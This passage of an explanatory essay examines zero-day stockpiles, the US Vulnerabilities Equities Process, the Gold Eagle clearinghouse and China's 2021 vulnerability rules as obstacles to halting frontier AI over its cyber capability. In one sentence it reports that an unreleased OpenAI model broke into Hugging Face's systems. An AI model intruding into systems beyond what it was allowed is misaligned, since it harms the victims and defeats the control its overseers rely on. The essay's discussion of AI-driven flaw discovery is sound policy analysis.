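# Intelligence agencies' zero-day stockpiles as an obstacle to halting AI over its cyber capability

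## What are zero-days, and what would it mean to halt AI over cyber capability?

A zero-day is a flaw in software or hardware that the maker does not know about and so has not patched. Whoever finds one may be able to break into any machine that runs the product. Intelligence agencies search for zero-days, buy them, and keep some secret for their own operations. A government's stockpile is the collection of flaws and attack tools it keeps secret in this way.

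AI models have started to search for these flaws too. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, Astra, had reached the level of cyber capability that the company's safety rules call Critical. Astra is the first model OpenAI has given that label, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some proposals go well beyond one company's rules and would stop the training of frontier models, the most capable of their day, once a model becomes too good at finding and exploiting flaws. Such a halt would affect the work of agencies that rely partly on secret flaws, and they might have reasons to resist it.

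### From coding mistake to installed patch

Programmers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. A bug is a vulnerability only if it lets someone make the product do what its owner did not intend. Even then, it may be useless to an attacker, for instance if a buffer can overflow but no path through the program lets an outsider reach it.

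The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. The flaw's history is unusually public. Much of what outsiders know comes from former NSA employees who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in 2017, in a story that the Daily Herald also ran as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*.

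An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit to get into a computer. An exploit is working code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Often the attacker then adds an implant, a separate program that stays on the machine and spies or does damage. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits collected by a private research group between 2002 and 2016, and found that the median exploit took 22 days to develop once the group had the flaw. The quickest took one day and the slowest 955. EternalBlue also needed work. Early on it crashed target machines so often that staff nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen", and operators had to get a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

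The period of secret use comes next, and for EternalBlue it lasted more than five years. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) tried to measure such periods using records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before the public learned of the flaw, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Bilge and Dumitras regard these durations as lower bounds.

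While a holder keeps a flaw secret, someone else may find it independently, which specialists call rediscovery or a collision. Bilge and Dumitras describe a possible case. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, relied on a Windows flaw that other malware had already been exploiting for more than two years when the flaw was disclosed in July 2010. Detection records cannot show whether two groups found it separately or one bought or copied it from the other.

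EternalBlue stayed secret until it was stolen. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. After learning that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017.

At what point did the flaw stop being a zero-day? Bilge and Dumitras lay out the life of a flaw as a series of dates:

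- $t_v$: the mistake enters the product
- $t_e$: attackers first exploit it
- $t_d$: the maker discovers it
- $t_0$: the public learns of it
- $t_p$: the maker releases a patch
- $t_a$: the last affected machine has the patch

They count an attack as a zero-day attack when $t_e < t_0$, so for them the status ends with public disclosure. Ablon and Bogart end it at $t_p$, when the patch is released. The strictest definition ends it at $t_d$, when the maker learns of the flaw. This fits the name best, since the "zero" refers to the number of days the maker has known. That date also matters most to an agency, because from then on someone else decides when the patch comes out.

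The best-known damage came after all but the last of these dates. The Shadow Brokers released the EternalBlue code a month after the patch, as International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* recounts, and criminals were soon using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. WannaCry, ransomware built around a modified EternalBlue, struck on 12 May 2017, hitting computers in more than 150 countries and disrupting British hospitals. It was not a zero-day attack under any of the definitions above. It worked because a patch protects only the machines that have installed it, a point Dumitraș (2015) also makes about the worms of the early 2000s. Much later, after ransomware had crippled city services in Baltimore, The Jerusalem Post reported that almost a million computers were still vulnerable to EternalBlue.

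Disclosure can therefore also do harm. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on the 18 flaws they studied increased after disclosure by a factor of up to 100,000, because criminals watch the announcements too. Some flaws never go through the whole sequence. A maker may rewrite the code and remove a flaw without noticing it, or abandon a product and never fix its flaws.

### What agencies want them for

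Intelligence agencies probably use zero-days most often for collection, which means reading a target's messages and files. One former NSA employee called the intelligence from EternalBlue "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

An agency may also break into a network long before it wants to do anything there, so that it has a way in when a crisis comes. The US intelligence community assesses that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have been preparing such access in American critical infrastructure, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Hackers can gain this access without a zero-day, although one helps when the target is well defended. Outright disruption is the rarest purpose and the best known, mostly because of Stuxnet. Most accounts say Stuxnet used four zero-days, but Buchanan, in *Nobody But Us*,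 puts the number at five or more and calls it unprecedented for a single operation.

Much hacking doesn't require zero-days. Ablon and Bogart think that many operations, perhaps most, rely on flaws that are already public. If a target is slow to install patches, an old exploit will work, and a deceptive email may make any exploit unnecessary. Zero-days are most useful against careful targets. They lose value through use, since each operation gives the target a chance to notice the exploit, get the flaw fixed, or reuse the exploit against others. An agency that lost its zero-days could therefore still hack, but it would lose some of its access to the targets that are hardest to enter.

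### One agency, two jobs

The NSA has always both intercepted foreign communications (signals intelligence) and protected American ones (communications security), as *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) points out. The protective work gets far less attention. David Kahn's well-known history of codebreaking gives about fifty pages to the NSA's interception and ten to its protective work.

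For a long time the two jobs hardly interfered with each other. Buchanan gives the example of the Second World War, when the Allies could break the German Enigma machine and protect their own SIGABA machine without conflict, because each side used its own equipment. Today an adversary's army and the US government may both run Windows. If the NSA keeps a Windows flaw secret so that it can spy on that army, it also leaves the government exposed. NSA staff saw this risk with the EternalBlue exploit. One of the former employees said that if a target found it and used it against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable." US agencies now weigh these interests against each other through an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

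One way to handle the conflict is a judgement known as NOBUS, for "nobody but us", under which an agency may keep a flaw if only that agency could find or exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray" supercomputers to exploit. Others might know about the weakness but be unable to exploit it, so the NSA would feel no duty to have it patched.

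The judgement depends on the agency knowing what its rivals can do, and Buchanan asks how anyone could be sure of that. He was already arguing that the NOBUS era was ending, chiefly because adversaries had become more sophisticated and strong encryption had spread. AI that searches for flaws could weaken the NOBUS assumption further, since a rival with a good model may need fewer brilliant people. EternalBlue shows a separate problem, which is that even if nobody else could have found the flaw or written the exploit, the Shadow Brokers could still release it because they had obtained the NSA's exploit.

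### The six parts of a cyber trigger

A cyber trigger is a stated level of AI cyber capability at which a halt is to begin. The closest thing in operation is a rule at OpenAI, which said in August 2026 that it would slow development of Astra because of what the model might be able to do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had made such a commitment over cyber risk before. The rule is much smaller in scope than a halt among nations, but it has most of the same parts, and anyone drafting a trigger would have to settle six of them.

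1. What is measured. OpenAI looks at whether a model can find flaws and write working zero-day exploits without human help. This is one of two conditions, either of which is enough for the Critical label.
2. The threshold. The exploits must cover "all severity levels" and work in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out that Astra met the standard, and a few weeks later said that Astra did.
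3. Who measures. Here the developer assesses its own model. A treaty might give the job to a government institute or an international body, which would then need access to the model and something realistic to test it on.
4. What stops. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the document that contains these levels, a model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them during development as well. In August the company was slowing work on one model, and its competitors were free to carry on.
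5. Who is exempt. A company's rule binds that company and nobody else. An agreement between states could cover everyone, or it could contain a security exemption, a clause that leaves military or intelligence activity outside the rule.
6. What ends the halt. For Astra the answer was the right safeguards, with OpenAI as the judge of whether it had them. Other drafts could use a fixed date, a vote or an outside inspection.

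OpenAI can also change the rule. On 18 August it said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision partly to Astra and partly to an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

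### Halting training, banning use, limiting access

People use "halt" and "pause" loosely for measures that would affect an intelligence agency in very different ways.

A halt, in the strict sense, is an agreed stop to training frontier models. Existing models would keep running, so an agency that already has one good at finding flaws could go on using it and would lose only the improvement it expected from the next one. A halt would be hard to confine to cyber skills. Withers observes that the best coding models have been general-purpose models or models derived from them. He adds that finding and exploiting flaws suits current training methods unusually well, because a computer can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. A developer who keeps training a general model may therefore end up with a model that is better at hacking without intending to.

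A ban on use would let developers keep training models, but would prohibit anyone from running them, either for any purpose or only to look for flaws. It would immediately affect any agency that already relies on such a model.

Access limits restrict who may use a capability but keep it in service. OpenAI had taken this approach by September. It planned to release Astra soon, offer its advanced cyber functions only to a group of testers at first, and then widen access for defensive work. An agency on the approved list might strongly favor this arrangement, because it would have a tool that most of its rivals lacked. The NSA's reported use of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, makes this plausible.

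People who want a cyber trigger for halting AI regard automated discovery of flaws as a danger, so their case for stopping grows stronger as models get better at it. A security service can see the same ability as a new source of zero-days. States were looking for such sources before the current models arrived. Buchanan describes how US intelligence intercepted the crash reports that Windows computers send over the internet, hoping that a software failure would reveal an exploitable flaw. Withers reports that China has dozens of government-backed efforts to automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, apparently inspired by a 2016 contest that the Pentagon's research agency ran.

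That is evidence that intelligence services want AI cyber capability, but none has publicly opposed a halt with a cyber trigger, as far as the open record goes. A service that wants the capability may also have to defend networks against everyone else's models. Whether it would resist a halt probably depends on the details listed above, especially what stops and who is exempt.

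## How does the United States decide whether to keep a flaw or report it?

An American agency that finds a zero-day is supposed to tell other agencies about it, and together they decide whether to warn the maker. The rules are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter. "Equities" here means the stakes that different agencies have in a decision. Under the charter, disclosure takes priority unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

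The charter is executive policy, so a president can rewrite it without Congress's approval. There is no public sign that anyone did so in 2025 or 2026, and two experts were still asking for changes to the process in September 2026.

### How the process became public

The idea for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) came partly from the NSA's own hackers, who thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers, according to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026). A 2008 presidential directive led to the VEP, as OODA Loop notes, and the first version took effect on 16 February 2010. The government did not publicly acknowledge it for four years.

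That changed because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Heartbleed let an outsider read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. In April 2014, days after the flaw became public, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for about two years and had used it. The NSA denied this, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence supported the denial by citing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it described as biased toward disclosure. Michael Daniel, then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and later one of the two critics just mentioned, then published a blog post listing the questions officials ask before they keep a flaw. He wrote that the administration had recently reinvigorated the process, which suggests that agencies had not been using it much.

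The White House released the full rules only after the Shadow Brokers had published the NSA's tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the charter as a response to the demands for openness that followed, and The Washington Times (2017) also links it to criminals' attacks using lost government tools.

### Who sits at the table

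The Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, makes the decisions. The charter gives seats to ten bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Justice Department's representation includes the FBI, and the Defense Department's includes Cyber Command, which runs military hacking operations, and the NSA's interception and protective staffs. A White House official directs the process because the drafters wanted a leader who did not belong to any one agency.

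The NSA also serves as the executive secretariat. It receives the submissions, alerts the other agencies, keeps the records and writes the annual report. It has to stay neutral in this role, but the arrangement is awkward because the NSA has an obvious interest in keeping flaws. The director of the process can give the job to another agency if that agency's head agrees.

### A browser flaw goes through the process

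Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular web browser. A malicious page can use it to run code on a visitor's computer, but only inside the browser's sandbox, a sealed-off area, so an attacker needs a second flaw to take over the whole machine. The NSA's interception staff want to use the flaw against a foreign ministry. The agency submits a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to "restrict", the charter's word for keeping a flaw.

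| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that found the flaw | "As soon as is practicable" |
| Notice | The NSA, as secretariat | 1 business day after acknowledging the submission |
| Claiming a stake, and agreeing or objecting | Any member agency | 5 business days |
| Talks, if someone objects | The submitting agency, the objectors and the secretariat | 7 business days |
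| Decision | The board, by consensus or else by vote | None fixed; the board meets monthly |
| Appeal | Any agency that claimed a stake | 5 business days after the board's preliminary decision |
| Disclosure | Usually the submitting agency | 7 business days, when possible |
| Review, if the board keeps the flaw secret | The board | Every year |

Suppose Homeland Security objects to keeping the browser flaw, the talks fail and the case goes to the board. If every stage takes its full time and the next meeting is a month away, the browser's maker hears about the flaw roughly nine weeks after the NSA submitted it. The median exploit in Ablon and Bogart's collection took far less time to build, so the NSA could easily have a working one before the board votes. The public text doesn't forbid an agency from using a flaw while the others are still discussing it.

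An appeal goes through the National Security Council's usual channels for settling disputes. The government does not disclose the flaw until the appeal is settled, so delay favours the side that wants secrecy. The review timetable also starts only when an agency submits the flaw, and the word "practicable" gives the agency some freedom over when to submit it.

### What the agencies weigh

An annex to the charter lists questions that the agencies should consider, most of them about defence. The agencies should consider how many people use the product and how much they rely on it. Hundreds of millions use this browser, including many federal employees. The agencies should also consider what an attacker needs and would gain. Here the victim only has to open a page, but the flaw does not get the attacker out of the sandbox. Other questions are whether anyone else is likely to find the flaw or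 acquire it some other way, whether defenders could detect its use, and whether users can protect themselves by changing a setting. The agencies should also consider whether people would install a patch before criminals worked out the flaw from it. Popular browsers usually update themselves within days, so a patch would protect most users quickly. The case for disclosure looks strong on these questions.

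The next group concerns intelligence, police work and military operations. Agencies ask what the flaw has already produced, what it might produce later, whether it helps against high-priority targets, and whether they could get the same information another way. They also ask whether disclosure would expose a source or a method. The NSA might argue that the ministry patches everything promptly and that the browser is the only way in. That argument is much weaker if the NSA also has an informant in the ministry.

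Finally, the agencies consider how the government's relations with industry and other countries would change if people learned that the United States had kept this flaw secret. That could be embarrassing if the flaw is in an American browser used all over the world.

I expect the board would disclose this flaw, but the charter gives no formula, weights or scores that would let an outsider check. Between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret, the board can also limit how agencies use it, warn other parts of the government and allies at a classified level, give some organisations protective advice without revealing the flaw, or tip off the maker indirectly. It might let the NSA use the flaw against the ministry for a few months and then disclose it. The case for keeping the flaw would be much stronger if it were in an old router that a foreign army still used, that few Americans owned and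 whose maker had gone out of business, because disclosure would protect hardly anyone.

### Flaws that never reach the board

Some flaws skip the review. The most important exclusion is for flaws where an agreement with a partner, or a sensitive operation, restricts what the government can do with the information. The agency holding such a flaw catalogues it internally and reports it to the board's chair. Other members learn only how many of these flaws each agency has. The details are in a classified annex.

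The charter's examples of such agreements include nondisclosure agreements with foreign or private-sector partners. An allied intelligence service may share a flaw on condition that the Americans keep it secret. A company that sells exploits can write the same condition into its contract, or sell access without explaining how the exploit works. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review.

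Nobody outside the government can tell how large this gap is. If agencies buy most of their exploits under such terms, most of the stockpile may go unreviewed, but the exclusion matters much less if they mostly find their own.

The definitions exclude other flaws from review. A flaw counts as publicly known once its maker is aware of it, even if there is no patch, so an agency can use it without review until it is patched. "Newly discovered" means discovered after 16 February 2010, and agencies may submit older flaws but don't have to. The review also does not cover badly configured devices, misuse of features that work as designed, or products that never had any security. Flaws that come from security researchers or incident response are excluded too, if the intention is to disclose them quickly. This last exclusion matters for the reports that AI companies now send to the government.

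### The public numbers

In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure covered only products made or used in the United States. The agency did not say how many flaws there were in total or whether it had used them before disclosing them. Reuters reported at the time, citing current and former officials, that it often had. The rest were flaws that the NSA kept for national security reasons or that makers fixed before the agency could tell them.

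A percentage also treats every flaw alike. An agency could disclose 91 minor flaws, keep nine that give access to the world's most common operating systems, and still report a 91 percent disclosure rate. The rate is also a poor guide to the size of a stockpile. If AI let the NSA find 10,000 flaws a year and the agency still disclosed 91 percent, it could keep up to 900 a year. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated in 2016 that the whole American stockpile was probably in the dozens.

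A 2019 law requires the government to report on the process to the congressional intelligence committees every year, with an unclassified part. The first public figures, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in early 2025, were for 2023. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP that year. Ten of them had been through the process in earlier years, so the board had apparently decided at first to keep them.

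That is some evidence that the reviews lead to disclosures. But the report did not give the number of flaws that agencies submitted or kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate from it to compare with the 91 percent. It also doesn't cover flaws that skipped the review.

### What EternalBlue cost

If the current rules had applied while the NSA was using the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, the board would have had about five chances to reconsider keeping it secret. It is not publicly known whether any board ever saw the flaw.

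The harm fell mostly on people with no connection to the NSA. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, and the health service estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue along with other tools in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House later put the total damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

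Some of this damage would have happened even without retention, since WannaCry's victims had not installed an available patch. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, some machines would still have been unpatched in 2017, though surely far fewer, and criminals would have had to write their own exploit. The NSA's secrecy left everyone exposed for those years, and its failure to protect its tools gave attackers a working exploit. I think the failure to protect the tools did more of the damage, but it could not have happened without the secrecy.

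Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator and formerly head of the NSA's hacking unit, gave the government's reply when the charter was released. He argued that disclosing every flaw would amount to unilateral disarmament. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him defending the use of some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The charter contains a related argument, that the government did not create these flaws and that others would keep finding and exploiting flaws even if it disclosed every one it knew of.

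Those points are reasonable. An agency sometimes learns about an attack only by breaking into the attacker's computers. But the argument only supports keeping some flaws for some time, and we can't judge from it whether five years was too long for one that affected nearly every Windows machine. A service could also adapt the disarmament argument to oppose a halt to AI training, by saying that rivals would carry on. Joyce was talking about disclosure, however, so he shouldn't be counted as an opponent of a halt.

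### The PATCH Act and the British process

Five days after WannaCry struck, members of both parties in Congress introduced the PATCH Act. It would have written the review board into law, made the Secretary of Homeland Security or a deputy its chair, and required reports to Congress. Neither chamber voted on it. The charter followed six months later and made the process more open, but it left the White House in charge and the NSA as secretariat. Others have continued to call for a firmer legal basis. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, for example, proposed a legal regime for disclosure, partly because methods of finding flaws were changing.

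Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its equities process in 2018. Under it, GCHQ also favors disclosure by default and reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year. A panel of technical experts looks at each flaw first. If they want to keep it, the case goes to a more senior board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's defensive cyber body, chairs the committee that oversees the process. The Foreign Secretary can settle the hardest disputes.

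In Britain the defensive side chairs the review, as the PATCH Act would have arranged in the United States. But the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so most of the argument stays inside one agency. The American board gives permanent seats to the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Britain shares the American weakness over flaws received from partners, since its process can leave out those an ally has already reviewed.

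### When a model supplies the flaws

This process depends on the number of flaws being manageable. If the American board met for eight hours every month and spent ten minutes on each case, it would get through 576 cases a year. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos alone had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which works on vulnerability disclosure. The board could approve uncontested cases in bulk, but specialists in up to ten agencies would still have five business days to review each one and decide whether they had a stake.

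Healey and Daniel argue that the United States must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations because of this flood, and their subtitle refers to moving beyond the VEP. Daniel's position is striking because he was the official who publicly defended the process after Heartbleed. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) also describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. It attributes much of the problem to the software industry, where companies spent decades releasing products quickly and leaving in flaws that models are now finding very fast.

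Any new process would have to define what counts as a discovery. The charter applies to a zero-day once the government has discovered it, and under its definition a flaw must be exploitable to count as a zero-day. A model that scans a browser might return thousands of suspected flaws, of which staff check only the most promising. An agency could plausibly say that the unchecked flaws are not discoveries, and submit a flaw only after confirming that it is exploitable.

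An agency might even stop keeping many flaws in reserve. If a model can find a way into a given product in a day, the agency can wait until it has a target and then run the model. The charter has rules about flaws but none about holding a tool that finds them on demand. I don't know of any public evidence that an agency works like this, so this is only a guess based on the incentives. If it is right, an agency's main asset would be the model rather than its stockpile.

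AI also makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw, which is one of the questions the board considers. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, both shortened the time they give makers before publishing a flaw, citing the growing chance that someone else will discover it. If the board took this seriously, it would disclose more flaws and review the ones it keeps more than once a year.

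The harm from keeping a flaw in common software secret may also be growing. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects that widespread vulnerabilities may again drive security incidents, as they did in January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm crippled internet traffic and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off for a week.

If the agencies had a much larger supply of flaws, they might disclose a larger share, because giving up one out of a thousand would matter little. Or they might disclose the same share as before and keep more in total, which the charter would also allow.

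### Gold Eagle

The Trump administration has responded to the flood mainly by building a separate channel for reports. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and security, and in mid-July the White House launched a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes it as an attempt to centralise the management of software flaws.

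The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, manage Gold Eagle together. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains how it is meant to work. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure volunteer to take part, coordinate their scanning so that they don't search the same code, and send in what they find. Gold Eagle checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates, and tells the makers of the affected products through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. It then helps set priorities and distribute patches. The centre behind VINCE dates from 1988, according to AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?*

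Gold Eagle exists to get flaws fixed, while the VEP decides whether to disclose a flaw that the government could use. Nothing published so far suggests that Gold Eagle replaces the VEP or changes its rules.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Volume is one problem. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in late October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He also said that security teams can safely ignore most vulnerabilities and should concentrate on systems connected to the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. That seems sensible for defenders with little time, but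 it also means that many flaws will stay unpatched even after someone has reported them. An intelligence agency could still use some of these if it had a patient operator and a second flaw to combine them with.

*Policy Pulse* made a more basic criticism in June, before the launch. It said the order sets out how the government will assess what AI models can do, but gives no route for disclosing the flaws they find. It also said the order makes it normal for AI companies to notify the government in advance, but not network defenders. The use of VINCE partly answers this by providing a route to the makers. But VINCE is older infrastructure, so the newsletter's complaint that existing channels were built for the pace of human researchers still applies.

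Companies also worry that if they report a flaw in their own product, a customer could later use the report in court. AEI treats protection from liability as the most important policy choice here, because companies can decline to take part.

They may also hesitate because the Department of War, which includes the NSA and Cyber Command, helps to run the system. A report that arrives before the maker has a patch describes a flaw that an attacker can use right away, so even a few weeks' access to incoming reports would be valuable to any offensive unit.

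The public descriptions don't settle whether the reports can reach those units. They mention no barrier between Gold Eagle and the department's offensive side, and they give no evidence that anyone there has used a report for an operation. The charter requires agencies to safeguard information about flaws that companies and researchers have found, and to encourage the finders to disclose. But an official could safeguard a report from outsiders and still pass it to a colleague with the right clearance. The exclusion for researchers' findings may also apply. If Gold Eagle reports count as flaws that someone intends to disclose quickly, the board never considers them and so can't forbid or limit their use before disclosure.

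An offensive unit could benefit from seeing who was scanning which products, even if it never exploited the flaws they reported. It would know when someone was about to find one of its own secret flaws, and could use that flaw while it still worked. A published rule on who may read the reports, and what they may do before a patch comes out, would address much of this concern.

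## What do China's 2021 rules require, and who sees the reports?

Five years before Gold Eagle, China set up a central channel for reports of software flaws, which product makers there must use. Under the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV), a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, often before a patch exists. Unlike the American VEP, which deals with flaws the government already knows about, the RMSV brings the government flaws that companies know about. Some reports can reach an office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.

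Three bodies issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the supervision of flaws, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has overall charge of it (Duan and Xie, 2021). The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, pursues people who exploit flaws illegally.

### What the articles require

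*Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, reprints all sixteen articles of the rules in a machine translation. The English is rough, with vulnerabilities translated as "loopholes", but the structure is clear.

| Article | Who it covers | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Providers of hardware and software in China, network operators, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes flaws | Scope of the rules |
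| 3 | The government departments | Real-time sharing of information about flaws, and joint assessment of serious ones |
| 4 | Everyone | No using flaws to endanger networks; no illegal collecting, selling or publishing |
| 5 | Providers, operators and platforms that collect flaws | An open channel for incoming reports, with logs kept for at least six months |
| 6 | Anyone who knows of a flaw | Encouragement to tell the provider |
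| 7 | Providers | Verification, a report to MIIT within two days, a patch, and help for users |
| 8 | Network operators | Immediate checks and prompt repairs of their own systems |
| 9 | People and organisations that find or collect flaws | Limits on publishing, and on sending flaws abroad |
| 10 | Collection platforms and finders | Registration with MIIT for platforms; encouragement for finders to report to state databases |
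| 11 | Organisations that find or collect flaws | Measures against leaks |
| 12–15 | Anyone who breaks the rules | Penalties, largely under the Cybersecurity Law |

Article 16 only sets the date the rules take effect. Article 8 applies very widely, because an "operator" is anyone who owns or manages a network. The law firm Garrigues notes that this covers most companies, since most have an internal network. But Article 8 only requires operators to fix their systems, not to report anything to the ministry.

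### Who has to report

The two-day reporting deadline in Article 7 of China's 2021 rules applies only to providers of network products. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a professional summary in English, also places the duty on the provider, "upon discovering or being informed" of the flaw. Articles 6 and 10 only encourage independent researchers to report. Many accounts get this wrong. For example, the security writer Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government.

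*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report and the best-known study of the system, is inconsistent on whether researchers who find flaws in other companies' code must also report to MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso suggest in a note that they must, but write in their conclusion that the rules do not expressly require this of independent researchers. The conclusion fits the text of the rules better.

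The deadline is most naturally read as two days after the provider discovers or learns of a flaw, whether its own staff found it or an outsider reported it. The paragraph that sets the deadline includes no starting point, but the preceding paragraph covers the provider's duties "after discovering or learning" of a flaw. The report must give the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and reach. Providers must report flaws of any severity.

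Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds the same kind of browser flaw as the NSA analyst in the earlier example. She may tell the browser's maker, even if it is a foreign company. If the maker is a provider in China, it has two days to tell MIIT. She can't publish the flaw before there is a patch unless she consults the maker and reports to the two ministries, which decide whether it can be published early. She may not exaggerate how dangerous the flaw is or publish a tool built to exploit it in attacks. During major national events, she needs police permission to publish anything about it.

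The rules also bar her from giving an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's provider. On a plain reading, this stops her from selling it to a foreign broker or demonstrating it at a foreign hacking contest. It would also stop her from sending it to VINCE, the American platform that Gold Eagle uses, because VINCE's operator did not make the browser.

The rules are less clear about sales inside China. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reported that Article 4 makes it illegal to collect, sell or publish information on vulnerabilities. But the translation puts "illegally" before those verbs, so other laws determine which sales are lawful. A domestic market in vulnerabilities could therefore continue, and the state could be one of the buyers.

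A researcher can obey the rules without ever contacting the government. But to get a flaw fixed, she will normally tell the maker, and a maker in China has to pass the report on to the government. Cary and Del Rosso call the result "near total collection" of flaws discovered in China. That seems too strong, since the rules do not cover a foreign maker with no business there or a researcher who tells nobody.

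### Alibaba and Log4j

In late 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba's cloud company, found a flaw of this kind in Log4j, free software that programs use to keep logs. By some estimates a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable. An attacker could sometimes exploit the flaw by typing a message into Minecraft's chat. On 24 November Chen privately emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the volunteer organisation that maintains Log4j. By 9 December he was warning Apache that people were discussing the flaw on security forums.

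Later that month MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about threats. Alibaba indicated in a statement that the problem was its failure to tell the ministry sooner.

The ministry may not have been enforcing the RMSV. Some news reports said it was, but an anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract, and the Wall Street Journal's reporting also suggested this. Telling Apache was lawful because Apache is the provider, and Article 9 allows a finder to tell a foreign provider.

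Alibaba may still have had a duty to report. Article 7 also covers flaws in "upstream" components, meaning software made by others that a company includes in its products. A provider that learns of such a flaw must notify the component's maker, and the two-day deadline for "relevant vulnerability information" appears to apply too. If Alibaba Cloud sold anything that contained Log4j, it arguably had to tell both Apache and MIIT. On this reading, a large technology company has to report nearly every flaw its staff find in common free software, because it probably uses that software somewhere in its products.

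The case worried the US Cyber Safety Review Board, quoted by the security company Duo. The board feared that enforcement might give Beijing access to serious flaws before anyone had patched them, and that Chinese researchers would stop warning foreign makers. Log4j was the only documented case of possible enforcement when Scott and colleagues wrote in 2022, so it's weak evidence of how strictly the ministry applies the rules to anyone else.

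### Where a report goes

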